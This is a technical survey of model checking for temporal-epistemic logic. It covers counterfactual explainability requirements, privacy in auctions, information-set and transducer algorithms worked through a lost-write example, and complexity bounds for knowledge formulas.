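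People affected by an automated decision often want to know what they could have done differently. To express this, Finkbeiner and Siber add a counterfactual operator to LTLK. The formula φ ◇→ ψ means that if φ had been true, ψ might have been true. It holds at a position in a run if ψ is true at the same position in at least one of the runs that satisfy φ there and differ as little as possible from the actual run. One run differs less than another if its differences from the actual run are only some of the other's.

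Their example is a hiring system that works in rounds. In each round, an applicant a applies with a field of work (accounting, sales or IT) and a gender, while a recruiter independently chooses a preferred field and gender. The applicant gets an offer if both match. The requirement is

G(¬offer → ⋁ K_a((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer)),

where the large disjunction ranges over all pairs α, β of the applicant's attributes and their negations. In words, whenever the applicant gets no offer, there is a pair of attributes of which she knows that applying with them might have brought one.

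Finkbeiner and Siber compare two versions of the system that have the same runs. In the transparent version, the applicant sees the recruiter's preference once both have chosen. In the opaque version, she sees only her own attributes and whether she got an offer. Suppose that a woman applies for IT in the first round, while the recruiter wants a woman for sales:

- **Transparent:** on every run the applicant cannot rule out, the recruiter wants a woman for sales. Changing her field to sales brings an offer on all of them, so she knows that "sales and female" would have worked.
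- **Opaque:** "sales and female" would have worked on the actual run too. But the applicant cannot rule out a run on which the recruiter wants a woman for accounting, and there it would not have worked. Every other pair fails on some run in the same way.

The transparent version satisfies the requirement from the first round on, and the opaque version does not. We again have to leave out position 0, because it comes before the first round and no run has an offer there.

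The position of the disjunction changes what this formula requires. If it is inside K, as in K_a ⋁((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer), the applicant has to know only that some change would have helped, and the opaque version satisfies the formula. Finkbeiner and Siber also want a weaker requirement, but they move the disjunction further in, to (⋁(α ∧ β)) ◇→ offer. Taken literally, this is too strong. Some pair of attributes is always true already, so the closest run where the disjunction holds is the actual one, and on that run there is no offer.

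Replacing "might" with "would" causes the opposite problem, because every system then passes, even the opaque one. Their semantics counts "if φ had been true, ψ would have been true" as true when no run satisfies φ, and the list of pairs includes impossible ones, such as "sales and not sales".

The engineer also has to decide which changes count. For example, the advice to apply as a man is of little use to a woman. Finkbeiner and Siber can exclude all runs on which the applicant's gender differs from the actual one. Even the transparent version then fails, because if the recruiter wanted a man, no change of field helps a woman.

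Model checking remains decidable when counterfactuals are added to LTLK. To prove this, Finkbeiner and Siber translate every formula into a first-order logic whose variables stand for points. This logic can express that one point comes after another on the same run, that two points have the same position on possibly different runs, and that a basic fact holds at a point. The truth clauses for LTLK's operators need nothing more, so they translate directly. Counterfactuals can also be translated, because the relation "closer than" is itself given by a formula that compares three runs. That formula must not contain counterfactuals, or the translation would be circular. A model-checking algorithm already existed for HyperQPTL, a still more expressive logic, so the translated formulas can be checked too. The worst-case complexity is enormous, but so is that of model checking LTLK without counterfactuals.

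### Explanations that give away secrets

An explanation given to one person can reveal something about another. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025) study this conflict in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, using a later version of the logic. They write ∃X K_a(X causes ψ) instead of listing pairs of attributes. The formula means that there is some X that agent a knows caused ψ. ∃X quantifies over sets of runs, and logics that allow this freely are undecidable in general. But once the modeller has fixed which actions may vary, each outcome has exactly one cause at each point, so the algorithm only has to check that the cause is the same at all the points a cannot tell apart.

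A variant of rock-paper-scissors in which players see only whether they drew or lost illustrates the formula. Someone who loses with rock knows that the opponent played paper and that scissors would have won. Suppose the game also has a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. Someone who loses with rock then doesn't know whether scissors or paper would have won, so the requirement fails when X ranges over the player's own moves.

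Their main example is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls step by step and the first bidder wins, with ties broken at random. A bidder who loses should know which of her own earlier bids could have won. The privacy requirement for Bidder 2 is G ¬K₁ bid₂, where K₁ stands for the knowledge of Bidder 1. They ran a prototype checker on three versions with two to five bidders:

| Version | What Bidder 1 sees besides her own bids, her own wins and the opening and closing | Knows which own bid could have won | G ¬K₁ bid₂ |
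|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | nothing | no | holds |
| Public | all bids | yes | fails |
| Signal | an anonymous signal when the first bid arrives | yes | holds with three or more bidders |

In the blind version, a losing bidder cannot tell how early the winning bid came. With more than two bidders, the signal reveals the timing but not the winner. With only two, it reveals both, because if Bidder 1 has not bid, the signal must come from Bidder 2.

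Finkbeiner and colleagues describe their privacy requirement as preventing Bidder 1 from knowing *whether* Bidder 2 bids at a given time, but the formula only prevents Bidder 1 from knowing *that* Bidder 2 bids. In the signal version, while the auction is open and no signal has come, Bidder 1 knows that nobody has bid, including Bidder 2.

The formula also lacks the past operator. Suppose the blind version has only two bidders, and Bidder 1 bids in the first step but still loses. She can only have lost a tie, so when the auction closes she knows that Bidder 2 also bid in the first step. This version still passes the check for the privacy requirement, because Bidder 1 learns of the bid only after it is made. The stronger formula G ¬K₁ P bid₂ fails on this run.

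## Checking a formula automatically, step by step

The lost write has only four runs, so a reader can check each by hand. Most models have infinitely many runs, so a program has to work on the finite graph that generates them. Computer scientists solved this problem long ago for linear temporal logic. If a finite graph has a run that violates a formula, it also has a violating run that eventually repeats itself for ever, so the program only has to look for a path that leads into a suitable loop. Knowledge complicates this because K_a φ also depends on runs other than the one being checked. The solution is to attach enough information to each state of the graph to determine what the agent knows there.

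### Memoryless agents

For a memoryless agent, the state itself is enough. Kong and Lomuscio (2017), in *Symbolic Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems against CTL*K Specifications*, use this to remove the knowledge operators one at a time. If no past operator occurs inside a K, the procedure for LTLK is as follows:

1. Choose a subformula K_a φ in which φ contains no knowledge operator.
2. Find the reachable states from which φ holds on every run.
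3. Give a state the new label k if every reachable state that looks the same to a passed step 2.
4. Replace K_a φ by k, and return to step 1 until no K is left.
5. Check the remaining formula with an ordinary LTL checker.

If φ is a basic fact, the program just looks it up in step 2. If φ is temporal, such as F lost, step 2 is an LTL check run from each state in turn. The procedure is correct because a memoryless agent's knowledge depends only on the current state. The label k therefore holds in exactly the states where K_a φ does, so replacing K_a φ with k cannot change the result. For common knowledge in a group, only step 3 changes. The program follows chains of states in which at least one member of the group cannot tell each state from the next.

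The formula G(lost → F K_a lost) requires agent a to discover every lost write. The fact *lost* holds in L1, L-missing, L-timeout and L-end. Agent a cannot tell L1, L-timeout or L-end from a state in which the record is stored, so only L-missing gets the label k. The LTL checker then tests G(lost → F k) and finds two violating runs. On r4 the check times out and k never holds. On r2 agent a sees "missing" at position 2 but forgets it one step later, and at position 3 the write is still lost and k never holds again. If the engineer only needs a memoryless agent to notice each loss once, she can write G((lost ∧ ¬Y lost) → F K_a lost), which applies only at the moment of the loss. This formula holds on r2 and still fails on r4.

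Step 3 has to be restricted to reachable states. The interpreted system for the lost write has an unreachable global state in which the database holds the record and a sees "missing". If the program counted that state as a look-alike of L-missing, a would never know that a write was lost. Huang and van der Meyden, in *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, add a second restriction for models in which the engineer has excluded some runs. A look-alike state must also lie on a run she allows, since a state can be reachable without lying on one.

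Giving the agent a clock changes the set of look-alikes again. Huang and van der Meyden treat formulas of the form X^d φ, where φ contains knowledge operators but no temporal ones. They first compute which states are possible at position d by starting from the initial states and taking all successors d times. Then they evaluate φ as for a memoryless agent, but count only those possible states as look-alikes. For the lost write, the possible states are {start} at position 0, {S1, L1} at position 1, the four states at position 2, and {S-end, L-end} from position 3 on.

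### From logs to information sets

An agent with perfect recall can know different things in the same state. In S-end, a knows that the record is stored if it saw "found", but not if the check timed out. Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden, in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, reduce this to the memoryless case by moving the memory into the state. They build a new graph with one state for every point of the system, in which the agent "observes" its entire log. A memoryless agent on the new graph knows exactly what an agent with perfect recall knows on the old one. But the new graph is infinite, so they look for a finite one that represents how the agents update their knowledge.

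For questions about the present state, a does not need the log itself. It needs only its *information set*, the set of states that are compatible with the log. The program can update this set without going back to earlier observations:

- At position 0, the set contains the initial states in which a would see what it has just seen.
- After each further observation o, the new set contains every successor of a member of the old set in which a would see o.

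*On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* writes the second rule as R(I) ∩ [s]_a, where R(I) is the set of successors of states in I, and [s]_a is the set of states that look the same to a as the new state s. With asynchronous perfect recall, the set I stays the same until a's observation changes. The program then applies the rule and adds all states that the system can reach from the resulting states without changing a's observation.

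Nine states have 2⁹ = 512 subsets, but agent a only ever has one of eight information sets:

| Set | Latest observation | Members | K_a lost | Next set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | sent | start | no | A2 |
| A2 | accepted | S1, L1 | no | A3, A4 or A5 |
| A3 | found | S-found | no | A6 |
| A4 | missing | L-missing | yes | A7 |
| A5 | timeout | S-timeout, L-timeout | no | A8 |
| A6 | nothing, after "found" | S-end | no | A6 |
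| A7 | nothing, after "missing" | L-end | yes | A7 |
| A8 | nothing, after a time-out | S-end, L-end | no | A8 |

K_a lost is true when *lost* holds in every member of the set, which happens only for A4 and A7. The table can be read as a machine that takes a's observations one by one and outputs, at every step, whether a knows that the write was lost.

### A transducer for each subformula

This works because *lost* is a fact about the present state. Whether X lost or P lost is true can depend on what comes next or what came before, so the states need extra information before the program can collect them into sets. Bollig supplies it with a *transducer* for each subformula φ. This is a finite graph that follows the runs of the system and outputs 1 at every position where φ is true and 0 at every other. The program builds the transducers from the inside out, starting with the basic facts. Bollig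 attaches facts to arrows and uses the strict versions of until and since. With facts attached to states and the ordinary operators, the rules are:

| Formula | What the transducer adds | When it outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| p | nothing | p holds in the current state |
| ¬φ | nothing | φ's transducer outputs 0 |
| φ ∧ ψ | the transducers for φ and ψ, side by side on the same run | both output 1 |
| Y φ | a bit that stores φ's previous output, and is 0 at the start | the bit is 1 |
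| φ S ψ | a bit that is 1 if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and the bit was 1 before | the bit is 1 |
| X φ | a guess, which must equal φ's output at the next position | the guess is 1 |
| φ U ψ | a guess, which must be 1 exactly if ψ is true now, or φ is true now and the next guess is 1 | the guess is 1 |
| K_a φ | a's information set, built from the states of φ's transducer | every member of the set outputs 1 |

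Past operators need only a bit of memory, because the past has already happened when the transducer has to output a truth value. For future operators, it has to guess the value. Each guess starts a separate path through the graph, and a path with a wrong guess should fail. For X φ, it fails one step later. For φ U ψ, a path with wrong guesses can pass the check at every step. On r4, agent a never learns of the loss, so F K_a lost is false throughout. The guesses 0, 0, 0, … satisfy the rule, but so do the wrong guesses 1, 1, 1, …, because each 1 is allowed as long as the next guess is also 1.

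To exclude the second sequence, Bollig uses a Büchi automaton, a finite graph that accepts an infinite path only if the path keeps returning to certain marked states. For φ U ψ, the marked states are those in which the guess is 0 or ψ is true. The all-ones sequence on r4 never reaches such a state, so the automaton rejects it. The conditions from all the other subformulas must also hold, as must the engineer's condition if she has excluded some runs of the system. For each run she allows, only the correct sequence of guesses meets all these conditions.

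### Removing dead ends

Before running the subset construction for K_a φ, the program must remove from φ's transducer every state from which no accepted path starts. Otherwise the information sets could contain wrong guesses that have not failed yet.

At position 2 of r2, agent a has just seen "missing". The only possible next state is L-end, so a knows that the write will be lost at the next position, and K_a X lost is true. The transducer for X lost has two states for this situation, L-missing with guess 1 and L-missing with guess 0. The state with guess 0 has no successor, because the write is lost in L-end. If the program leaves that state in the information set, the state outputs 0, and the program wrongly evaluates K_a X lost as false.

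A dead end can also have successors. On r4, the guess 1 for F K_a lost continues forever without being accepted. Excluding runs can create dead ends too, even without a guess. Suppose the model has a state in which the network is down for good, and the engineer excludes all runs that stay there because she trusts the network to recover. Paths in the graph can still lead to that state. To find all dead ends, the program looks for the loops that satisfy every acceptance condition, works backwards from them along the arrows, and deletes whatever it has not reached.

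Leaving a dead end in a set has the same effect as including an impossible run in the model, so the check can wrongly report that detection fails or miss a leaked secret. Engelhardt and colleagues avoid this by considering only models in which every state has at least one allowed path starting from it.

### Why the construction is correct

Bollig's proof depends on an invariant:

> After agent a observes o₀ … oₙ, its information set contains exactly the transducer states that some path from an initial state reaches at position n while producing these observations.

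The proof is by induction on n. At position 0, the set contains by definition the initial states with observation o₀. Now suppose the invariant holds at position n. A path with observations o₀, …, oₙ₊₁ that reaches a state t′ at position n + 1 consists of a path to some state t at position n and an arrow from t to t′. By the invariant, the old set contains t, so the update puts t′ in the new set. Conversely, the update adds t′ only if t′ has observation oₙ₊₁ and is a successor of some t in the old set. By the invariant, some path with observations o₀, …, oₙ reaches t, and the arrow from t to t′ extends that path to t′.

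It remains to show that all members of the set output 1 exactly when a knows φ.

1. Suppose all members output 1, and take any run on which a has made the observations o₀ … oₙ. The transducer has an accepted path that follows this run. By the invariant, the state of that path at position n is in the set, so it outputs 1 and φ is true there. This holds for every such run, so a knows φ.
2. Suppose a knows φ, and take any member t of the set. By the invariant, some path reaches t with the observations o₀ … oₙ. Because the program has removed all dead ends, this path continues to an accepted infinite path, which follows a run of the system. On this run a has made the same observations, so φ is true at position n, and t outputs 1.

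The invariant holds with or without dead ends. Only the second step requires removing them, because a path that ends at a dead end belongs to no run, and a's knowledge implies nothing about it.

### Finding r4

The transducer for K_a φ combines each state of the system with a's current information set. For K_a lost this gives eleven reachable pairs:

| Pair | State | a's set | *lost* | K_a lost | Next pairs |
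|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | A1 | no | no | 2, 3 |
| 2 | S1 | A2 | no | no | 4, 6 |
| 3 | L1 | A2 | yes | no | 5, 7 |
| 4 | S-found | A3 | no | no | 8 |
| 5 | L-missing | A4 | yes | yes | 9 |
| 6 | S-timeout | A5 | no | no | 10 |
| 7 | L-timeout | A5 | yes | no | 11 |
| 8 | S-end | A6 | no | no | 8 |
| 9 | L-end | A7 | yes | yes | 9 |
| 10 | S-end | A8 | no | no | 10 |
| 11 | L-end | A8 | yes | no | 11 |

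S-end and L-end each occur twice, because what agent a knows in them depends on what it saw at position 2. Otherwise, the graph has the same runs as the original.

For F K_a lost, the program adds a guess to each of the 11 pairs, and 13 of the 22 possible combinations lie on an accepted path. Pairs 1 and 3 keep both guesses, since a may or may not find out later, and each of the other nine keeps one. The program then applies the table of rules twice more, once for the implication and once for G, to complete the transducer for the whole requirement. Finally, it searches for an accepted path that outputs 0 at position 0. The run followed by any such path violates the requirement, and if there is no such path, the model satisfies it.

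By hand, it is quicker to search for a run that satisfies the negation, F(lost ∧ G ¬K_a lost). We delete pairs 5 and 9, where K_a lost is true, and look for an infinite path that starts from a pair in which the write is lost. One such path goes from pair 3 to 7 and then to 11, which loops. Adding the first step gives 1, 3, 7, 11, 11, …, and the states in these pairs are those of r4: start, L1, L-timeout, L-end, L-end, …. No other run violates the requirement, because every run that loses the write goes through pair 3, and the only alternative to 7 from there is 5.

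The information sets also contain the explanation missing from r4. On r4, a ends up with the set A8, whose other member is S-end. S-end comes from S-timeout in A5, which comes from S1 in A2, which comes from start. These states form r3, so a tool that stores the sets along a counterexample can show the engineer both runs.

### Knowledge about another agent's knowledge

To evaluate K_b K_a lost, the program treats the graph of eleven pairs as a new system and builds b's information sets from the pairs. They have 2¹¹ = 2,048 subsets, of which b can have six:

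| Set | Latest observation of b | Pairs | K_b K_a lost | K_b W_a lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | sent | 1 | no | yes |
| B2 | accepted | 2, 3 | no | no |
| B3 | ran | 4, 5 | no | yes |
| B4 | timeout | 6, 7 | no | no |
| B5 | nothing, after "ran" | 8, 9 | no | yes |
| B6 | nothing, after a time-out | 10, 11 | no | no |

K_b K_a lost requires K_a lost to be true in every pair in b's set, and none of b's sets meets this condition. K_b W_a lost requires a to know whether the write was lost in every pair in b's set, which means that a's set in each pair contains only lost states or only states that are not lost. B1, B3 and B5 meet this condition. In B1, a knows that nothing has been lost yet.

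b's sets have to contain a's information sets, because plain states alone don't capture what b knows about a's knowledge. From position 3 onwards, b's set of plain states is {S-end, L-end} on all four runs. But on r1 and r2, b knows that a knows whether the write was lost, and on r3 and r4, b knows that a does not know this. The two situations differ only in a's information sets, which are {S-end} and {L-end} in B5 but A8 in both pairs of B6.

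A formula such as K_c K_b K_a lost needs a third round of the subset construction, on a graph that combines each state with b's set of pairs. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* organises these rounds by attaching to each state one information set for every agent. On this larger graph, the program evaluates the innermost knowledge formulas as if the agents were memoryless and replaces them with labels. It then repeats the process on the labelled graph, again starting from perfect recall. Each round removes one change of agent from the formula. K_a ¬K_a lost needs only one round, because agent a knows the same things at all points it cannot tell apart, so its information set is enough to evaluate both operators.

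### Searching without storing the subset graph

With two agents, each state of this larger graph consists of a system state and two sets of system states. The nine-state model gives 9 × 2⁹ × 2⁹ = 2,359,296 combinations, and again only eleven are reachable, so a program should construct sets only as it encounters them.

Huang and van der Meyden do this for formulas G φ in which φ is about a single agent's present knowledge. They start with the agent's possible information sets at position 0 and repeatedly apply the update rule for every possible observation until no new set appears. They then evaluate φ in each set separately. For the secrecy requirement G ¬K_b lost, the search produces five sets of plain states: {start}, {S1, L1}, {S-found, L-missing}, {S-timeout, L-timeout} and {S-end, L-end}. Each contains a state in which the write is not lost, so the requirement holds. Huang and van der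 Meyden warn that this method is unlikely to be practical if a large model has many such sets, because the program keeps a list of all of them.

*On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* avoids even the list. Its procedure follows one path at a time and overwrites each step with the next. For formulas without past operators and without one agent's knowledge nested inside another's, it searches for a violating run as follows:

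1. Choose the length of the part before the loop and the length of the loop itself.
2. Start in the initial state, with the corresponding information set for each agent, and guess which subformulas of the negated requirement are true there.
3. Guess the next state, update the information sets, and guess which subformulas are true now. Check that the new guesses fit the old ones under the rules for X and U. Check each guess about K_a φ by evaluating φ for every member of a's set.
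4. On entering the loop, save a copy of the current state, the sets and the guesses.
5. At the end of the loop, check that all of these are the same as in the saved copy, and that every until formula still waiting for its second part has received it somewhere in the loop.

If φ in step 3 contains temporal operators, evaluating it requires another search of the same kind. For r4, the first part is start, L1 and L-timeout, and the loop is the single state L-end. With nine states and two agents, the current information sets take 18 bits, and the saved copy takes another 18.

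Both lengths need an upper limit, or the search might never stop. If a violating run exists, removing the steps between two occurrences of the same configuration gives a shorter violating run, so the number of possible configurations is a sufficient limit. This number is exponential in the size of the model, but a counter needs few digits to reach it.

A real computer cannot guess, so it has to try the alternatives systematically. Walter Savitch's theorem shows that it can do this with at most about the square of the memory a guessing program would need. This saves only memory, because the program may compute the same information set many times and can still take exponentially long.

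### Formulas about the past

This procedure keeps sets of system states, which is enough as long as the formulas refer only to the present and the future. Suppose the engineer asks whether b knows that a time-out has occurred, written K_b P timeout. From position 3 on, the answer is yes on r3 and r4 and no on r1 and r2. But b's set of plain states is {S-end, L-end} in both cases, because the set contains every state the system might be in now but not how the system got there.

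The transducer for P timeout fixes this with one bit, which changes from 0 to 1 when a time-out occurs. Each end state then has two versions. After a time-out, b's set contains S-end and L-end with bit 1, so K_b P timeout is true. After a check that finished, the set contains both states with bit 0, so K_b P timeout is false.

In an example from Bollig and colleagues, two runs with different pasts produce the same log. A hidden fact p holds at the first position of one run and never holds on the other. The agent sees nothing on either run, and both reach the same state q. If we track only states, the agent's set of possible states is {q}, which does not show whether P p is true. With the extra bit, the set contains both q with p in the past and q without it, so the agent does not know that p occurred.

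Their procedure therefore keeps sets of pairs, each made up of a system state and a state of an automaton for the formula. To evaluate K_a φ, they build the automaton for ¬φ and look for a pair in a's set that shows φ might be false. In such a pair, the automaton state represents φ as false now, and some infinite path from the pair satisfies the acceptance conditions of both the system and the automaton. Agent a knows φ exactly if its set contains no such pair. Checking for an infinite path replaces removing dead ends in advance, which would require the program to go through the whole graph first. The procedure can need a lot of memory, since the automaton can have exponentially many states and a set needs one bit for every possible pair.

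The program needs a second information set when one K_a occurs inside another, as in K_a G ¬K_a lost, which means that a knows it will never know that the write was lost. To look for a counterexample, the program follows a possible future and checks at each position whether K_a lost has become true. That depends on what a will have observed by then, so the program updates the set for the inner K_a along that future. At position 1, one possible future leads through L-missing, where the inner set becomes {L-missing}, so the formula is false. At position 2 of r4, after the time-out, the inner set is {S-timeout, L-timeout}, and in every possible future it is {S-end, L-end} from then on, so the formula is true.

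## What each gain in expressiveness costs

In the lost write example, agent a had eight possible information sets and agent b had six. Other models need far more, some more than any computer could store. The growth depends mainly on what the agents remember, how often a formula switches from one agent's knowledge to another's, and which temporal operators occur inside K.

### Measuring cost

Complexity theorists classify a problem by how the worst-case time or memory needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. For model checking, the input is the model together with the formula. A problem is in PTIME if some algorithm solves every input of size n in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n³. It is in PSPACE if some algorithm solves it using an amount of memory bounded in the same way. That algorithm may still run for 2ⁿ steps, because it can reuse memory.

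EXPSPACE allows about 2ⁿ bits of memory (more exactly, 2 raised to a fixed power of n), and 2-EXPSPACE allows about 2^(2ⁿ). In general, k-EXPSPACE allows a tower of k twos with n on top, and PSPACE is the case k = 0. With n = 5, the tower equals 32 for k = 1, 4,294,967,296 for k = 2, and a number with about 1.3 billion digits for k = 3. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

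*On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* gives the complexity of model checking for LTLK and two branching-time relatives, CTLK and CTL*K. The branching-time languages can also express that something happens on some or on all continuations of the present history. CTL*K contains the other two languages. In the table, k is the formula's alternation depth, and formulas have no past operators.

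| Agents' memory | CTLK | LTLK | CTL*K | Effect of adding common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | none |
| Clock only | PH-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | none |
| Perfect recall, synchronous or not | (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete | (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete | (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Synchronous perfect recall, but no learning | PH-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | none |

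Linear temporal logic without knowledge is already PSPACE-complete. Adding the knowledge operator K gives LTLK, which stays in the same class if agents are memoryless, or if they have perfect recall and the alternation depth is 1. The exact complexity at greater depths had been open for 20 years, and the best earlier algorithm's complexity was one exponential higher.

PH, the polynomial hierarchy, is a series of complexity classes inside PSPACE. The first level contains questions of the form "is there a solution that is easy to check?", and each further level adds a switch between "for some" and "for all". The PH entry for agents with only a clock corrects the conference version of the paper, which called this problem PSPACE-complete based on a proof announced by Huang and van der Meyden. Van der Meyden confirmed that the proof shows only that the problem is hard for every level of PH, so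 its exact class is still open.

### Why each change of agent adds an exponential

In a model with 10 states, agent a's information set is one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and a program can record the current one in 10 bits, one for each state. To evaluate K_b K_a φ, the program must also track which of these sets a might have, as far as b can tell. There are 2^1,024 possible collections of such sets, a number with 309 digits, and recording one collection takes 1,024 bits. For K_c K_b K_a φ, the program needs collections of collections, and recording just one takes 2^1,024 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

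The exponent in the table is k − 1 because the program stores only the current sets and overwrites them at each step. At depth 1 a set takes as many bits as the model has states, at depth 2 exponentially many, and so on. Since formulas can nest K to any depth, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the memory needed for all of LTLK, which makes the problem non-elementary.

Nesting one knowledge operator inside another adds to the depth only when the agent changes. K_a ¬K_a φ therefore has depth 1. K_a φ ∨ K_b φ also has depth 1, because neither operator is inside the other. K_a K_b K_a φ has depth 3, although it mentions only two agents. Five of the six requirement patterns introduced earlier have depth 1, and the sixth, G W_b W_a φ, has depth 2.

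The lost-write example needed only eleven pairs of states and sets, so a real model may stay far below these limits. But a proof based on a tiling problem shows that no algorithm can stay below them on every model.

### The tiling argument

Each tile is a square with a colour on each edge. The problem is to decide whether tiles of certain types can fill a grid of fixed width and any height so that touching edges have the same colour, with one given tile in the first corner and another somewhere in the last row. Each row can represent the contents of a computer's memory, and the matching rules can ensure that each row follows from the previous one by one step of computation. Solving the problem for rows of 2ⁿ tiles is therefore as hard as any problem in EXPSPACE.

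The proof turns such a puzzle into a small model whose runs write out a grid, tile by tile and row by row, with an n-bit column number for each tile. The difficulty is to check that a tile matches the one above it, which comes 2ⁿ tiles later. A small model cannot remember a whole row, but knowledge can make the comparison:

1. On some runs, the model puts hidden marks on two tiles in neighbouring rows. It has to remember only the first marked tile, and it makes the fact *good* true if the second one matches.
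2. Agent a₂ does not see these marks, so as far as it knows they could be on any two tiles in neighbouring rows. A statement that a₂ knows has to hold for every such pair.
3. Only pairs in the same column have to match. Agent a₁ sees the marks on the tiles, but not a second kind of mark, which other runs put on one bit of the first column number and on the corresponding bit of the second. On those runs, *good* means that the two bits are equal. So a₁ knows "if bits are marked, then *good*" exactly when the two column numbers agree in every bit.

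The whole check is one formula of depth 2:

K₂((tiles marked ∧ K₁(bits marked → good)) → good)

For rows of 2^(2ⁿ) tiles, a column number has 2ⁿ bits, again too many for a small model to track. The model therefore pairs each bit with its position. With n = 2, a row has 16 tiles, and the column number 14 appears as the bits 0, 1, 1, 1 (lowest first), each with its own two-bit position. Comparing two such numbers means comparing the bits at the same position, and checking that the positions match takes another change of agent. The two agents can alternate, so no third agent is necessary.

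For each height of the tower, the formula stays the same and only the model grows with the puzzle, so the complexity cannot be avoided just by keeping formulas short. Removing the shared clock does not help either. If every agent sees a bit that flips at each step, asynchronous perfect recall behaves exactly like synchronous perfect recall, so the same proof applies.

### Past operators

Bollig and colleagues proved in 2026 that past operators make even depth 1 EXPSPACE-complete. One agent and a single K are enough.

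As with P timeout, the program has to store a bit for each past operator inside K. With m such operators, each state can occur in up to 2ᵐ versions, and the information set needs a bit for each version. For 10 states and 20 past operators, the set needs about 10 million bits instead of 10.

The proof that this cost is unavoidable again uses tiles, with rows of 2ᵐ tiles and two hidden marks. A single agent has to know that the two marked tiles match if the second is the next tile with the same column number as the first. The formula can use past operators to refer back to the marked tiles and compare their column numbers, so the second agent is not needed.

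This result is less worrying than it looks because the proof uses a longer formula for wider rows. For a fixed formula, the number of versions of each state is also fixed, and the memory remains polynomial in the size of the model. The formulas for detection and secrecy contain a single P, which at most doubles the number of bits. The engineer can also move that bit into the model by adding a fact *faulted*, which becomes true at the first fault and stays true, and then writing K_a faulted instead of K_a P fault. The EXPSPACE bound still holds when deadlines are added as a basic operator F≤D, with D written in ordinary digits, so a deadline of 1,000 steps does not require 1,000 next-step operators.

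### Common knowledge

Adding common knowledge makes model checking undecidable for two or more agents with perfect recall. Engelhardt and colleagues credit this result to van der Meyden and Shilov. The halting problem can be used to explain why.

For any computer program, we can build a model whose runs write out two snapshots of the program's memory side by side, one cell per step. The second snapshot shows the memory one instruction after the first. A finite model can check this because each instruction changes only a few neighbouring cells. On some runs, agent a sees the earlier snapshot and agent b sees the later one, and on the others they swap.

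Suppose the actual run shows snapshots 0 and 1, and b sees snapshot 1. Then b cannot rule out a run that shows snapshots 1 and 2, on which a sees snapshot 2. On that run, a cannot rule out a run that shows snapshots 2 and 3, and so on through the whole computation. A formula with ten nested K operators covers ten links of this chain, but common knowledge covers the whole chain. "It is common knowledge that the program has not halted" is therefore true only if the program never halts within the amount of memory the run has written out so far. Runs have no maximum length, so an algorithm that could check whether this formula always holds could also decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

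Agents that remember nothing, or only know the time, cannot compare whole snapshots in this way. For them, common knowledge leaves LTLK in PSPACE.

### What the classes leave out

Two problems in PSPACE can differ greatly in practice. Engelhardt and colleagues point out that formulas tend to be short and models large, so it matters more how the difficulty of checking a fixed formula grows with the model. For linear temporal logic without K, checking time is proportional to the size of the model. For LTLK with memoryless agents, it is polynomial. With perfect recall, a single agent and one fixed formula are enough to make the problem PSPACE-hard in the size of the model. Going from 10 states to 20 raises the number of possible information sets from 1,024 to 1,048,576.

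A clock records only a number, but it can also take a lot of computation to check. Suppose the system starts in one of five separate loops, with 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 states. The model has 39 states, but the set of states that are possible at a given time repeats only after 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 15,015 steps. The hardness proofs for clock semantics use such loops to run through every combination of true and false for a list of statements.

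All the classes in the table assume that the input lists every state, but engineers rarely write models that way. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that n yes-or-no variables can describe exponentially many states, and that the input languages of model checkers such as MCMAS and MCK translate naturally into such descriptions. The eight facts of the lost write have 256 combinations, although only nine are reachable. With 30 variables there can be about a billion states, and a single information set, stored as one bit per state, takes about 134 megabytes.

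The difficulty of model checking can depend on how the system is described. This effect is clear in ATL, a logic about what agents can achieve, though ATL is a different logic from LTLK. When agents are fully informed, model checking for ATL takes polynomial time if the input lists all the states, but is complete for exponential time if the input is a compact program.

Halpern and Vardi's older results concern *validity*, meaning whether a formula is true in every system of a certain class, whereas model checking tests a formula against one given system. The no-learning assumption tends to make validity harder to decide, because an algorithm that looks for a counterexample has to construct a system that obeys the restriction. The same assumption can only make model checking easier, because it removes some of the possible inputs. A proof that a logic is "undecidable" or "non-elementary" may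 therefore have no bearing on checking a particular model.

### Ways to pay less

**One agent.** If a formula mentions only one agent, its depth is at most 1, however deeply the operators nest. The engineer gives up requirements about what one agent knows of another's knowledge, but she can sometimes recover them. In the lost-write model, a knows whether the write was lost exactly when *sent ∨ P ran* is true, that is, at the start or once the check has returned an answer. The requirement G W_b W_a lost then splits into two formulas of depth 1:

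- G(W_a lost ↔ (sent ∨ P ran))
- G W_b(sent ∨ P ran)

If both formulas hold, the original does too, because two formulas with the same truth value at every point can replace each other inside K. This avoids an exponential increase in complexity, but the engineer has to guess the condition. If the first formula fails, the engineer has to find a better condition or check the original formula directly.

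Engelhardt and colleagues show that model checking with perfect recall is in PSPACE, even with nested and common knowledge, if agents can communicate only by broadcasting messages to all agents. A shared channel that every agent reads may meet this condition, but a database that returns results only to the agent that queried it does not.

**No learning.** If synchronous agents with perfect recall never learn, what an agent can rule out depends only on the initial state and the number of steps since then. The program needs one set of possible states for each initial state, and from those sets it can evaluate common knowledge and any nesting of K. But such an agent can detect only faults it could have predicted from the start, so this case is of little use for an agent that checks its own work. For asynchronous agents with perfect recall and no learning, it is not known whether the problem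 is decidable when formulas include common knowledge.

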